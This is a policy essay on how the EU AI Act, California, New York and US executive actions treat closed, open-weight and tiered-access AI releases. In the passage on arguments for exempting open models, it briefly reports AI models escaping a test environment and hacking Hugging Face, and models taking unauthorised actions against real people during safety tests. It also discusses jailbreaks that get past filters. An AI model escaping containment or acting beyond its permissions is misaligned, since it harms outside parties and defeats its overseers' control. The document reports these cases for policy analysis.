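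A model just below the compute threshold would have a better chance of staying out of the heavier category if it were available only to vetted users than if it were on a public API. Project Glasswing had about 200 member organisations worldwide, so a program of that size would fall far short of the criterion's 10,000 users in the EU. But the criterion counts users regardless of who they are, so 10,000 hospitals with verified staff count the same as 10,000 businesses that signed up with an email address.

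The Commission might be able to designate a model because of its reach alone, but the argument against this seems stronger. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, and that definition governs the whole category. The provider of a popular but unremarkable chatbot could therefore argue that having many customers doesn't give its model such capabilities. The argument for designation is that the Act lets the Commission act on "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models, which suggests that impact might be enough. The Commission would be safer using reach as supporting evidence than as the only ground.

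A provider that later restricted access could ask for a reassessment. A drop from 12,000 business users to 200 would be a new and objective fact about the model's reach. It would help the provider much less if the Commission had based its decision on the model's capabilities, because restricting access would then be another mitigation, and the reasoning in paragraph 40 would apply.

### Where closed release earns credit

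Once a model is in the heavier category, its provider has to show that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level, and release mode matters at this stage. Measure 5.1 of the EU code of practice calls for safety mitigations that suit the way the company releases the model. One of its examples is staged access, such as limiting an API to vetted users, admitting more people as monitoring results come in, or not publishing the weights at first.

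Although vetting is on a list of examples, the company still has to show that its measures are appropriate to the particular risk and hold up against people trying to defeat them.

Tighter access could also reduce a provider's assessment and reporting work. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) ties the depth of assessment and the detail of reports to the level of risk. A provider with convincing evidence that few misusers could reach its model might therefore file a shorter report on misuse than one with open sign-up. This lighter treatment leaves the model's legal category unchanged, and the Commission can withdraw it without reclassifying the model.

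The code also provides ways to reassess a model when access to it changes. A company must run light tests at points it chooses and justifies in advance, and user access is one of the suggested triggers. For example, a company could commit to retesting its model before expanding access from 200 organisations to 5,000. It must also review its safety framework, the document that sets out how it manages these risks, at least once a year after launch, and sooner if its safeguards become materially less effective. A company that discovered widespread fraud in its identity checks could not wait for the annual review.

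The framework is due within four weeks of the notice to the Commission and at least two weeks before launch. In the earlier example, the company that gave notice in January would need its framework by February, seven months before its September launch. The framework would have to describe the company's planned protections, possibly including access limits, but the company could still revise them. The full risk assessment before launch is a better time to judge the release, because by then the company should know who will get the model and on what terms.

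Closed release brings more security duties. Companies that follow the code must protect a model's weights against theft until they publish or securely delete them. The code exempts a model from this requirement if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. A thief would gain little by stealing such a model. A closed model's lead over open-weight models is therefore both the best reason to give closed release some credit and the reason to require strong security.

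On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can now demand information, test models, require more mitigations and have a model recalled from the EU market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall would work much better against a closed model than against one that people had already downloaded. This makes closed models easier to regulate, but only while the regulator has powers over them.

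### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used in their own fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply to large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. They must publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

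Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Because "use" is enough, selling access through an API is deployment. The law makes an exception for access given mainly so that someone can develop or evaluate the model. That exception would cover an outside laboratory testing the model's safeguards, but probably not a bank in a trusted-access program that used the model to find flaws in its own software.

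When developers deploy a model, they must publish a report that includes its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. These access conditions don't change the developer's category. Some duties begin before deployment. Large developers must assess catastrophic risks from their own internal use of a model and regularly send the state a summary. Their frameworks must also cover how they protect unreleased weights.

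New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025 and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Release mode could have mattered a great deal under that test, because a company could have argued that vetting users made an otherwise unreasonable risk acceptable. The state then amended the Act to follow California's approach and dropped the ban, but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days.

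| Law | What triggers the heaviest duties | Does API access count as release? | Effect of closed release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, unless the provider rebuts the presumption, or a Commission decision | Yes | Can help show that the provider has reduced the risk |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Yes | Can form part of the company's safety framework |
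| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The same figures as California | Yes | Can form part of the company's safety framework |

The revenue test grants relief based on a developer's revenue, not on how widely its model is available. A start-up with $100 million in revenue could train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publish its weights without owing the duties of a large developer. A company with $10 billion in revenue would owe all of those duties for the same model, even if it gave access to only 50 customers. The test spares small companies a cost they might struggle to pay, but it doesn't match duties to the danger of misuse.

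### Reasons to leave release mode out of classification

One reason for leaving release mode out is that a regulator that receives a notice in January can't test identity checks that will start in September. It would have to rely on the company's plans, and a company that wanted lighter duties would have an incentive to promise strict checks.

This supports leaving how a model is released out of the first decision, but not necessarily out of every later one. Training compute is also only an estimate when the notice is due, so the EU requires the company to keep counting. The Commission could similarly place a model in the heavier category at first and reconsider at launch, when the provider's vetting process would exist and the Commission could examine it. This would require a second decision for every model whose provider wanted credit for restricting access, often under pressure to finish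 before the launch date.

That second decision could be hard to frame, because a model may not have a single release mode. The Commission treats all versions a provider develops from the same large training run as one model. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would presumably fall in the same category, even though their exposure was very different.

The way a model is released can also change after the decision, as it did within 12 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the Commission had accepted a company's arguments against classification, the company would have to notify it again as soon as it knew a substantial change was coming. But the guidelines don't make the company wait for an answer, so it could tell the Commission on Monday that it plans to publish the weights and then release them on Friday.

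The most persuasive reason to keep closed models in the heavier category is that its duties supply much of the evidence on whether closed release is working. For example, the AI Office expects providers of models with systemic risk to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of the weights. If the Commission moved a model out of the category because its weights were private, that reporting duty would end. The provider would still have to report a substantial change in the facts, but it would no longer have to do the security and incident-tracking work that would help it notice a theft.

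Samwald and colleagues give a related reason for tracking incidents from the start. Information about the events leading up to a serious incident is often scattered, and a company may have lost some of it by the time it realises what happened. Suppose a customer's account makes strange requests in March, a security team sees unusual data transfers in April, and the model's weights appear online in June. Without organised records, the company might be unable to work out how the weights were stolen. Moving the model back into the heavier category in June wouldn't recover the lost information.

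Supporters of a lighter designation could answer that it should require security, incident reporting and regular tests of the access checks. This would solve most of the problem but remove much of the benefit, because companies would still have to do the work that generates the evidence. They would save mainly on assessment and paperwork, which the EU can already reduce without changing the designation.

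### Equal duties for unequal risks

The best argument against the current approach is that it puts the same duties on companies whose models pose very different risks. Anterola and colleagues roughly estimate that releasing a model's weights openly would add more than 400 times as much harm from cyberattacks as offering the same model only through trusted access.

The fixed cost of compliance could also be highest per customer for the most cautious releases. Suppose the notice, the framework, incident tracking and annual reviews cost €6 million a year for any model in the category. That is €30,000 per customer for a provider with 200 vetted customers and €20 for one with 300,000 API customers. If the first provider passed the cost on, it would have a reason to admit more customers, which would increase exposure.

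This effect is probably small for leading models, because €6 million is small compared with the cost of training one and a company may sell the same model to the public as well as to vetted customers. It could matter more for a specialised developer that has just passed the threshold and has no public product.

Companies that publish their weights and companies that serve a few vetted customers both owe a risk assessment, but passing it could be far harder for those that publish. A company with vetted customers can use its access controls to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. A company that publishes its weights has to reach the same conclusion while assuming that some users will remove the safeguards and that nobody will be able to stop them. It may need to make the model less dangerous before release, as Moonshot tried to do with K3.1 Pro, or decide not to publish.

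The fixed duties, however, don't shrink much when exposure does. The EU's principle of proportionality allows it to reduce some of them for a model released only to vetted users, by asking for shorter reports or fewer repeat assessments. The company would stay in the heavier category and keep sending incident reports to the Commission. California and New York could similarly base the level of detail they require in reports on exposure as well as revenue. These changes would answer most of the complaint about cost without requiring regulators to decide, months before launch, that a dangerous model would stay with people who could be trusted with it.

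## Legal exemptions for open models

Some rules treat open and closed models differently, but they mostly lighten the duties on open models, whereas a lighter designation for API-only access would favor closed ones. The EU exempts many open-source developers from some paperwork. The Trump administration has reportedly left open-weight models out of its process for reviewing powerful models before launch. A short-lived US export rule controlled the weights of some closed models but not published weights.

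### The EU's open-source exemption

The AI Act has four exemptions for open-source AI, according to Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025). Two concern general-purpose models and together remove three duties. The provider doesn't have to write technical documentation for regulators on how it trained and tested the model and what the tests found. It doesn't have to prepare documentation for companies that want to build the model into their products. And if it is based outside the EU, it doesn't have to appoint a representative there.

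The provider must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission explains that releasing a model under an open licence doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer dealt with copyright.

The exemption mostly helps developers of mid-sized models. The Commission usually treats a model that generates language as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP. A model loses the exemption if it poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 FLOP. An open model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore qualify.

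To qualify, the developer must publish the model's weights, a description of its architecture and information on how to use it, including its capabilities and limitations. The licence must let people obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model freely. A research-only licence would not qualify, nor would one that required a separate agreement once a product had, say, 100 million users. The developer may restrict uses that would seriously threaten public safety, as long as the restriction is proportionate and doesn't unfairly target particular groups.

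To keep the exemption, the developer also can't require payment for the model. The Commission's examples of payment include charging commercial users while giving academics free access, requiring users to buy a support contract, and offering the model only on the developer's own platform if users have to pay or see paid advertisements there. Collecting personal data also counts as payment, unless the developer uses the data only to keep the model secure. Developers can charge for optional extras, so a company that published its weights and also sold API access should be able to keep the exemption. A company that offered only API access would not qualify, even if access were free, because its weights would still be private.

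Developers may verify who users are before letting them download the model, provided that the checks don't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. This vetting can't keep the model away from anyone for long, because the licence must let every recipient pass the model on. The first person to clear the check could legally post the file for everyone else.

The Commission justifies the exemption by saying that open models can support research, innovation and economic growth, and that publishing the weights and accompanying information already provides a high level of transparency. The transparency argument is only partly convincing. An outsider with the weights can test the model extensively and still not know how the developer trained it, or that the developer's own testers had found it giving accurate advice on poisons. The technical documentation would contain that kind of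 information. The Commission accepts that published weights reveal little about training data, and they also reveal little about a developer's test records.

The gap matters less for weaker models, and once a model poses systemic risk, an open licence no longer excuses the provider from any of these duties. A developer near the compute threshold would be wise to keep records while still exempt. If further training took its model from 9 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, it would have to document work that it may not have recorded at the time.

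The EU's amendments of July 2026 did not change the rules for general-purpose models, according to *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) by ACT, a trade group that had wanted relief from those rules.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), bases designation on tested capability instead of training compute. Under the order, signed on 2 June, several agencies must develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations, and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models have reached that level, after consulting other officials.

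Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for developers to train their models to pass them. A developer also can't work out for itself whether its next model will exceed the threshold, so the order lets developers ask the government while a model is still in development.

A developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. All of this is voluntary. The order states that it doesn't authorise a mandatory licence or permit for developing, publishing or releasing AI models. The American designation is therefore much lighter than the European one, which carries duties that the Commission can enforce with fines.

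The order doesn't distinguish between open and closed models, but its timetable fits closed releases better. The timetable is based on the government seeing a model first and trusted partners next, much as Anthropic gave Project Glasswing's members early access to Mythos Preview. A company that publishes its weights on the first day has no partner stage, so it's unclear when its 30 days would start.

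### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they previewed it on 4 August to companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, but had no plans to publish it. Public knowledge of its contents comes from people briefed on those meetings.

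Several sources told Axios that a covered model under Trump's AI framework must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*. It excludes open models, and nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026) reported the same exclusion, citing two sources.

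The review could be demanding for closed models. During the 30 days, the model would sit in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and the company would have to limit its own employees' access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, notes that companies' internal use of unreleased models has been overlooked in many earlier proposals. This part of the review concerns use inside the company rather than by customers, and a developer that planned to publish its weights could use its model internally in the same way.

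The exemption may not last. On 5 August, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials had told the industry they were considering adding open-weight models to the framework. A week later, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing WIRED, said the administration was preparing to include them once they reached frontier-level capabilities.

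No one has publicly confirmed that this happened. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the framework was still unpublished on 13 October, and it was still unclear which models it covered. The administration could have changed the rule since August without outsiders knowing.

For now, the exemption may make little difference to American developers. Even Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 175 days behind the leading closed models at its release. A model that far behind might not count as state-of-the-art even if the framework covered open models. The exemption would start to matter when an American open model got close to the frontier, and officials reportedly want to end it at that point.

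More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the tests but none to hide how the program works. He seems right, at least about release mode, because telling developers whether publishing a model's weights exempts it from the review would reveal nothing about the tests. A company needs that information to choose between offering an API and a download.

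### The 2025 export rule

The Biden administration had made a similar exemption in export law. Its rule on advanced chips, published on 13 January 2025, also controlled the export of certain closed models' weights but excluded any model whose weights were public. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, shortly before most of its requirements were due to take effect.

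The exclusion made practical sense because an export licence controls who receives something, and it can't do that for a file that anyone can already download. This suggests that export controls are the wrong tool for published weights, but it doesn't show that published weights are safe. *The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that the controls reached only a narrow class of models and left most open-source development outside them. The exclusion also apparently meant that a company that couldn't get a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer could have published them instead, making them available to everyone, including that customer.

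### Arguments for exempting open models

*Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece by the independent researcher Burak Oktenli, gives the fullest defence of the August exclusion. Oktenli argues that a review before launch suits a closed model because the developer controls the model, its safeguards and its release date, whereas an open model soon has thousands of altered versions. A government test of the original could be out of date within days, yet still lead users to think the government had approved the version they were running.

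Testing an open model before release can give false reassurance because people can modify it after downloading it, but the possibility of such variants is also a reason to test the original more thoroughly. Testers can remove the model's refusals and retrain it before release, which gives officials at least a rough idea of what the variants will be able to do. Downloaders might still find ways to make the model more dangerous, so these tests would give a minimum estimate of the danger. Waiting until after release to test doesn't solve this problem, because by then nobody can delay the release or insist on changes. With a closed model, a government that missed something before launch can still ask the company to fix it.

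Competition with China is probably the most politically powerful argument. Oktenli says China would gain from any policy that made American open models slower or more expensive to release. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests the exclusion may be a sign that the administration wants more American open models. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, written a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Stout (2026) sees the dispute as less about what AI can do than about who may build, copy and distribute it.

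A voluntary review of up to 30 days wouldn't slow American developers much. It would have added at most a month to Ergo's 175-day lag, and less if Amazon had run its own final tests at the same time. A review that officials could extend indefinitely would be a more serious obstacle. Oktenli supports voluntary review of closed models but objects to mandatory testing before release, which the article says would push the government towards licensing. The executive order rules out licensing, but a later administration could replace it.

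Small developers may struggle to pay for months of legal and compliance work, which Oktenli says the largest companies can absorb. This is a fair reason to exempt small developers from some duties, but a weaker reason to exempt every open model, because some developers of open models, such as Amazon and Nvidia, are among the largest companies. A capability threshold already protects most small developers. Axios reported that many companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework.

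Oktenli also argues that published weights let independent researchers inspect a model, repeat each other's findings and develop defences. Operators of critical infrastructure can run the model on their own machines instead of sending sensitive data to a company. Closed models provide these benefits only with special arrangements. But most outside researchers can start work only after the weights are public, so if they discover that the model is dangerously good at designing malware, criminals already have it too.

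Supporters of the exclusion can point out that the worst recent incidents involved closed models. OpenAI said in July that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face later counted 17,600 hacking actions over about four days, according to Mitchell. Nolan reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. These incidents support close scrutiny of the companies with the most capable models, but not a distinction based on release mode, because a model can escape from a laboratory whether its developer plans to sell access to it or release the weights.

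Oktenli still proposes that the government encourage open developers to share reproducible test results, and that high-risk deployments face tests of the whole system, including its tools and network access. Oktenli also concludes that capability should trigger scrutiny. If so, it's hard to see why two equally capable models should be treated differently before release.

### Arguments against

The most obvious criticism of the exclusion is that it exempts powerful open models from review, even though, as PYMNTS notes, they are difficult to recall after release. Officials would review only the models that a company can still repair after launch.

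Removing the exclusion wouldn't resolve another complaint from critics, that the framework misses the models that worry Washington most, the open-weight releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. The framework is voluntary, and Chinese companies would have little reason to hand unreleased models to American security officials. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy as saying that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for these models. The government can still test such models once they are available, as CAISI did with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

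For American companies, the exclusion could make closed release less attractive. Suppose two companies have equally capable models. One plans to offer its model to 200 vetted hospitals and electricity companies, and the other plans to publish the weights. The first would face a review of up to 30 days, limits on its own staff's access and possibly a dispute over who counts as a trusted partner. The second would face none of this, although far more people could misuse its model.

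The size of that penalty depends on how voluntary the review turns out to be. Some people in the industry think launching without a review would be risky, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Nolan that the administration was creating "de facto licensing". The exclusion spares open developers a substantial burden if declining the review leads to trouble with the government, but very little if companies can decline without consequences.

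The exemption may also hurt the developers it is supposed to help. Nolan reports that some people fear customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". A bank choosing between two models of similar quality might well pick the one that had passed through a federal review, even if the review covered nothing relevant to the bank. Some companies that work with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model for review. Letting them submit models voluntarily would remove this disadvantage without imposing anything on developers that preferred not to.

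### Whether both kinds of relief can coexist

A law could both exempt open models and give closed models a credit, as long as each measure removes only duties that the release mode makes less necessary. The table applies that test to models below and above the threshold for the heavier category.

| | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | Users can examine the model themselves, so the provider can owe less documentation | The model's limited capability keeps it out of the heavier category, and staying closed earns nothing more |
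| Above the threshold | No ground for relief from capability testing; duties that publication makes pointless, such as guarding the weights, can end | Access checks may reduce misuse, so they can count towards duties on misuse |

Below the threshold, it makes sense to ask for more documentation from closed providers than from open ones. A company that builds medical software on someone else's API can't inspect the model, so it depends on what the provider discloses. With an open model, the company can run its own tests on the weights. A closed provider may have excellent identity checks, but those don't measure how often the model gets a dose wrong.

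Above the systemic-risk threshold, the main concern is large-scale harm, and being able to examine a model doesn't stop anyone from misusing it. The EU follows this reasoning by ending its documentation exemption for open models at systemic risk and letting closed providers cite limits on access as part of their case that they have reduced the risk. The EU's code of practice does free developers of powerful open models from having to protect the weights once they publish them, but by then that duty no longer has a purpose.

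By contrast, the reported American framework gives relief from capability testing to open models above the threshold, where the case for relief is weakest. If the administration does add frontier-level open models, most of this inconsistency will disappear.

The two kinds of relief conflict if both remove the same duty. Suppose ten models are above the threshold: four have public weights, three go only to vetted customers, and three are on public APIs. If the open models are exempt from testing because outsiders can examine them, and the vetted ones because few misusers can reach them, the government tests only the three on public APIs. It learns nothing in advance about the models that anyone can download, and nothing about the vetted ones, which may be the most capable.

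If a law exempted both closed and open models from testing, a developer could also use one exemption after the other. A model like Kimi K3.1 Pro could be exempt at launch because it was closed, and exempt 12 days later because it was open, without a regulator ever having examined it.

*Beyond the Binary* proposes several tiers of release, with a model's openness depending on its demonstrated safety and the risks of the particular context. A powerful open model would therefore need more evidence of safety before release than a closed one. The EU's exemption for weaker models fits this approach because models with little dangerous capability would need little evidence, but exempting frontier-level open models from testing would conflict with it.

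A government can legitimately favour powerful open models for their benefits to research or competition, but exempting them from safety tests is a poor way to do so. It could pay for a small developer's tests, lend it computing power or promise to finish its review within a fixed time. Any of these would help the developer compete, and the government would still find out what the model could do before anyone downloaded it.

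## Which access tier should set the designation

A law that gave credit for restricted access would have to deal with companies that offer one model through several tiers, each with its own entry checks and safeguards. Judging the model by its least restricted tier, which sounds cautious, would be ambiguous, because "least restricted" could mean the tier that is easiest to enter or the tier whose model refuses least. In trusted-access programs, the tier whose model refuses least is the hardest to enter.

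Anthropic's current top models, for example, differ in both access and safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that anyone can use Fable, while organisations have to apply for Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards, which therefore refuses less. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* newsletter described Mythos Preview in similar terms, as "less-restricted but gate-kept". OpenAI's plan for cyber defence follows the same pattern by offering vetted experts models that are more capable and more permissive.

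The US government had to choose between the two ends of the access range in June, when it began to lift its controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It first let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that the government's letter didn't mention any change for Fable 5. Officials apparently worried more about who could use a model than about how much it refused. This was a decision in one dispute, though, and they cleared Fable 5 four days later.

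Sometimes no tier is the least restricted in every respect. *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5 with Trust-Based AI Access* describes access that depends on the area of risk as well as on trust in the user. If one tier lifted only the cyber blocks and another lifted only the biology blocks, a regulator would have to compare them separately in each area of risk.

Tiers can also differ in how independently the model may act. *MAIAM* proposes a scale from 0 (a system that only responds to prompts) to 4 (one that can acquire resources, start other agents or change how it is deployed). A tier that has strict filters but lets agents run unattended for days could be more dangerous than one with looser filters where the model only answers questions.

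### An invented case

Suppose a company offers one model through three tiers, and each would-be misuser sends one harmful request a year. All the figures are invented.

| Tier | Users | Would-be misusers | Harmful requests blocked | Successes | Harm per success | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 10 million | 1,000 (1 in 10,000) | 95% | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Verified | 5,000 | 1 (1 in 5,000) | 50% | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
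| Specialised | 100 | 0.1 (1 in 1,000) | None | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 |

Misusers make up a larger share of users in the vetted tiers because people planning serious harm have more reason to try to get into them. Each successful misuse also does more harm, because the model gives those users more help and they are more likely to know how to use that help.

The specialised tier accounts for about 65% of the harm, even though nearly all the successes occur in the public tier. That share depends heavily on the assumption that a success in the specialised tier does 1,000 times as much harm as one in the public tier. At 500 times, the two tiers would account for equal harm.

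There are four kinds of rule a law could use. The regulator could ignore the tiers and judge the underlying model, let the least restricted tier decide, add up the harm from all the tiers, or give each tier its own category. Suppose the law allows the lighter category when expected harm is below 60 units a year. The rules then give these results, with a row for each meaning of "least restricted":

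| Rule | What the regulator counts | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the underlying model | What it can do without safeguards | Heavier |
| The easiest tier to enter decides | 50 units, from the public tier | Lighter |
| The tier that refuses least decides | 100 units, from the specialised tier | Heavier |
| Add up all the tiers | 155 units | Heavier |
| Give each tier its own category | 50, 5 and 100 units | Heavier for the specialised tier, lighter for the others |

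So the same model could get either category under a law that mentioned only the "least restricted tier".

### How companies could respond to each rule

To judge the underlying model, a regulator needs to know its training compute or how it performs in tests with its safeguards turned off, but nothing about the customers. Under this approach, a company can't get a lighter designation by adding or rearranging tiers.

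According to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the EU already works this way, so a version the provider fine-tunes for a new tier doesn't count as a new model. The drawback is that the company gets no credit for restricting access. In the invented case, if it closed its public tier, harm would fall from 155 to 105 units but the category would stay the same.

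If the easiest tier to enter sets the designation, the regulator has to know how well the public version's filters withstand attempts to bypass them. It could ignore the vetted tiers, and companies would exploit that. Suppose the company added a free demonstration version that needed no account and blocked 99.9% of harmful requests. If a million people used it, 100 might be misusers, and an average of 0.1 harmful requests would succeed. The demonstration would now be the easiest tier to enter, so the regulator would judge the company on about 0.1 units of harm while its other tiers still caused 155.

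The company could also release a more dangerous version behind a token check, such as a box that users tick to say they work in security. To prevent this, the law would have to specify how strict a check must be before a tier counts as restricted.

If the tier that refuses the fewest requests sets the designation, the regulator needs to know about every tier, however small. One unfiltered account for an electricity company could put the whole model in the heavier category, so the provider might turn that customer away, which would be bad for cyber defence. *Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, 2025) proposes tightening access as cyber capabilities become more dangerous, through approaches called Promote Access, Manage Access and Deny by Default. Even under the strictest approach, defenders would get priority so that they can prepare for attackers who get similar capabilities.

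This rule also gives companies no reason to keep strong filters on the public tier. Once the specialised tier had set the designation, the company could cut the share of public requests it blocked from 95% to 50%. Successes on the public tier would rise from 50 to 500, but the designation wouldn't change.

Adding up the tiers avoids both problems. The calculation is:

**total harm = the sum, over all tiers, of users × share who are misusers × share of harmful requests not blocked × harm per success**

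The regulator needs four figures for each tier. Splitting or renaming a tier doesn't change the total harm. A new tier adds its own harm, minus the harm from any misuse it draws away from the other tiers. The company is most likely to gain an advantage by submitting low estimates of the share of misusers and the harm they do, which outsiders can't easily check.

The law should use total harm, not average harm per user. If the company signed up another 10 million public users with the same share of misusers, total harm would rise by about a third, to 205 units, but the average would fall by about a third. If the law used the average, a company could therefore earn a lighter designation by adding users.

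Separate categories require the same figures, but the regulator compares each tier with the limit separately. One advantage is that a company could open a tier for defenders without increasing the duties on its public product. But it could also split the specialised tier into two groups of 50 people, each accounting for 50 units, and both would qualify for the lighter category. To prevent this, the regulator would have to treat tiers with similar users and permissions as one.

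A harder problem for separate categories is that the tiers share the same weights. Someone who stole them would have the capabilities of every tier at once. A universal jailbreak, a general way past the public filters, would have a similar effect while it worked. If all 1,000 public misusers could then do as much harm as a misuser in the specialised tier, and kept to their usual pace, they would do about 2,700 units of harm in a day. Most of them probably lack the skill, but even if only one in 100 had it, they would add about 27 units in a day, more than half of what the public tier normally causes in a year.

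Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but when it suspended the model, it had said that someone would probably find one eventually. A regulator therefore can't treat the public tier as a separate, weaker model.

### Tiers the public doesn't see

Unless the regulator judges only the underlying model, it needs a complete list of tiers, and a company's public price list won't provide one.

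A company's own staff may have the freest access. Suppose 2,000 employees can use the invented model without filters, and one in 10,000 would misuse it. That adds 200 units of expected harm, more than the three advertised tiers combined. The company can supervise its staff more closely than its customers, so the true figure might be much lower, but outsiders would need evidence of that. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to approve advanced models roughly as the US approves aircraft designs, lists unsanctioned deployment, including inside the company, as one of five major challenges. Counting only people would also leave out AI agents running in tests, like those that broke into Hugging Face this year.

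Government customers may want a version with fewer limits. Anthropic disputed with the Pentagon for months over extra guardrails that the company wanted on military use. After contract talks broke down, the Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, according to Wingrove and Metz. A provider that accepted looser terms might have a tier whose details it couldn't legally disclose. The regulator would need staff with security clearance, and would be judging an arrangement made by another part of its own government. If lawmakers decide to leave military use out of the calculation, they should write the exclusion into the statute and still require the company to report that the tier exists.

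Cloud platforms create a different problem, because customers may reach what looks like the same tier through several companies with different checks. Suppose a tenth of the public tier's users came through a host whose filters blocked only 50% of harmful requests. That host's users would succeed 50 times and everyone else 45 times, nearly doubling the tier's successes. The regulator should treat such a host as a separate tier.

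A provider can prevent some of these differences by setting the same terms everywhere. For example, the technology site VKTR reported that Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also covers traffic through other companies' services.

### Parts of a workable rule

It seems best to base the category on the underlying model by default, and to use the total harm across all tiers to decide how far to reduce the company's duties on customer misuse. If lawmakers wanted tiers to change the category itself, they would need stricter versions of the same safeguards.

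The company would first declare its tiers. For each tier, it would state who is eligible, how they are checked, which version of the model they get, what that version blocks, which tools the version can use, which companies host it and how many people use the tier. These declarations should be legally binding. Under the scheme in *Certified Safe*, an approved model gets a deployment card that sets out the legal conditions for offering it and the safety measures the company must maintain. If the card listed the tiers, opening an undeclared one would break the law.

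The regulator would then need evidence for each tier. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the EU's code already requires a report on the model before release that covers outside evaluations, and updates as the risks change. A tier-based rule could also require test results for each tier's filters and entry checks. *MAIAM* suggests a useful default, in which a system that hasn't yet demonstrated its safety gets the narrowest access its tier allows or moves provisionally to the next tier up. Similarly, a company that hadn't supplied its evidence would get no credit.

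A clean record would be weak evidence that a small tier is safe. In the hypothetical case, the specialised tier has the highest expected harm, yet there is about a 90% chance that none of its users misuse the model in a given year. To be 95% confident that fewer than one user in 1,000 misused the model, investigators would have to examine about 3,000 users and find no misuse, but the tier has only 100 users.

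Testing the entry checks directly would be more practical. If testers submitted 59 false applications and the company rejected every one, they could be 95% confident that it would accept fewer than 5% of similar applications. The regulator would still have to estimate how many people apply intending to misuse the model, and whether they are better than the testers at getting past the checks.

Evidence about filters should distinguish minor failures from serious ones. Anthropic has proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily people can find it. A scale like this would keep a company from losing its credit over a jailbreak that reveals nothing new. But Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, some of which sell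 their own models, so the regulator should decide which scores should make a company lose its credit.

Companies should also have to give notice before they loosen a tier. According to Samwald and colleagues, the code of practice only requires companies to give the EU's AI Office access to an updated safety framework within five business days of confirming it, which may be after the change has taken effect.

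Loosening a tier would include admitting many more people, weakening the entry checks, removing blocks, adding tools or bringing in a new host. Small changes to a filter can add more harm than large changes in the number of users. In the invented case, lowering the share of public requests blocked from 95% to 90% would add 50 units of harm, while expanding the verified tier from 5,000 to 50,000 users would add 45.

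Companies adjust their filters all the time, often to stop them from blocking harmless requests, and a regulator couldn't review every adjustment. A company could instead commit to a minimum, such as blocking 94% of harmful requests on a fixed test, and give notice only before going below it. It should never have to wait before tightening a tier, because it may need to close a gap within hours.

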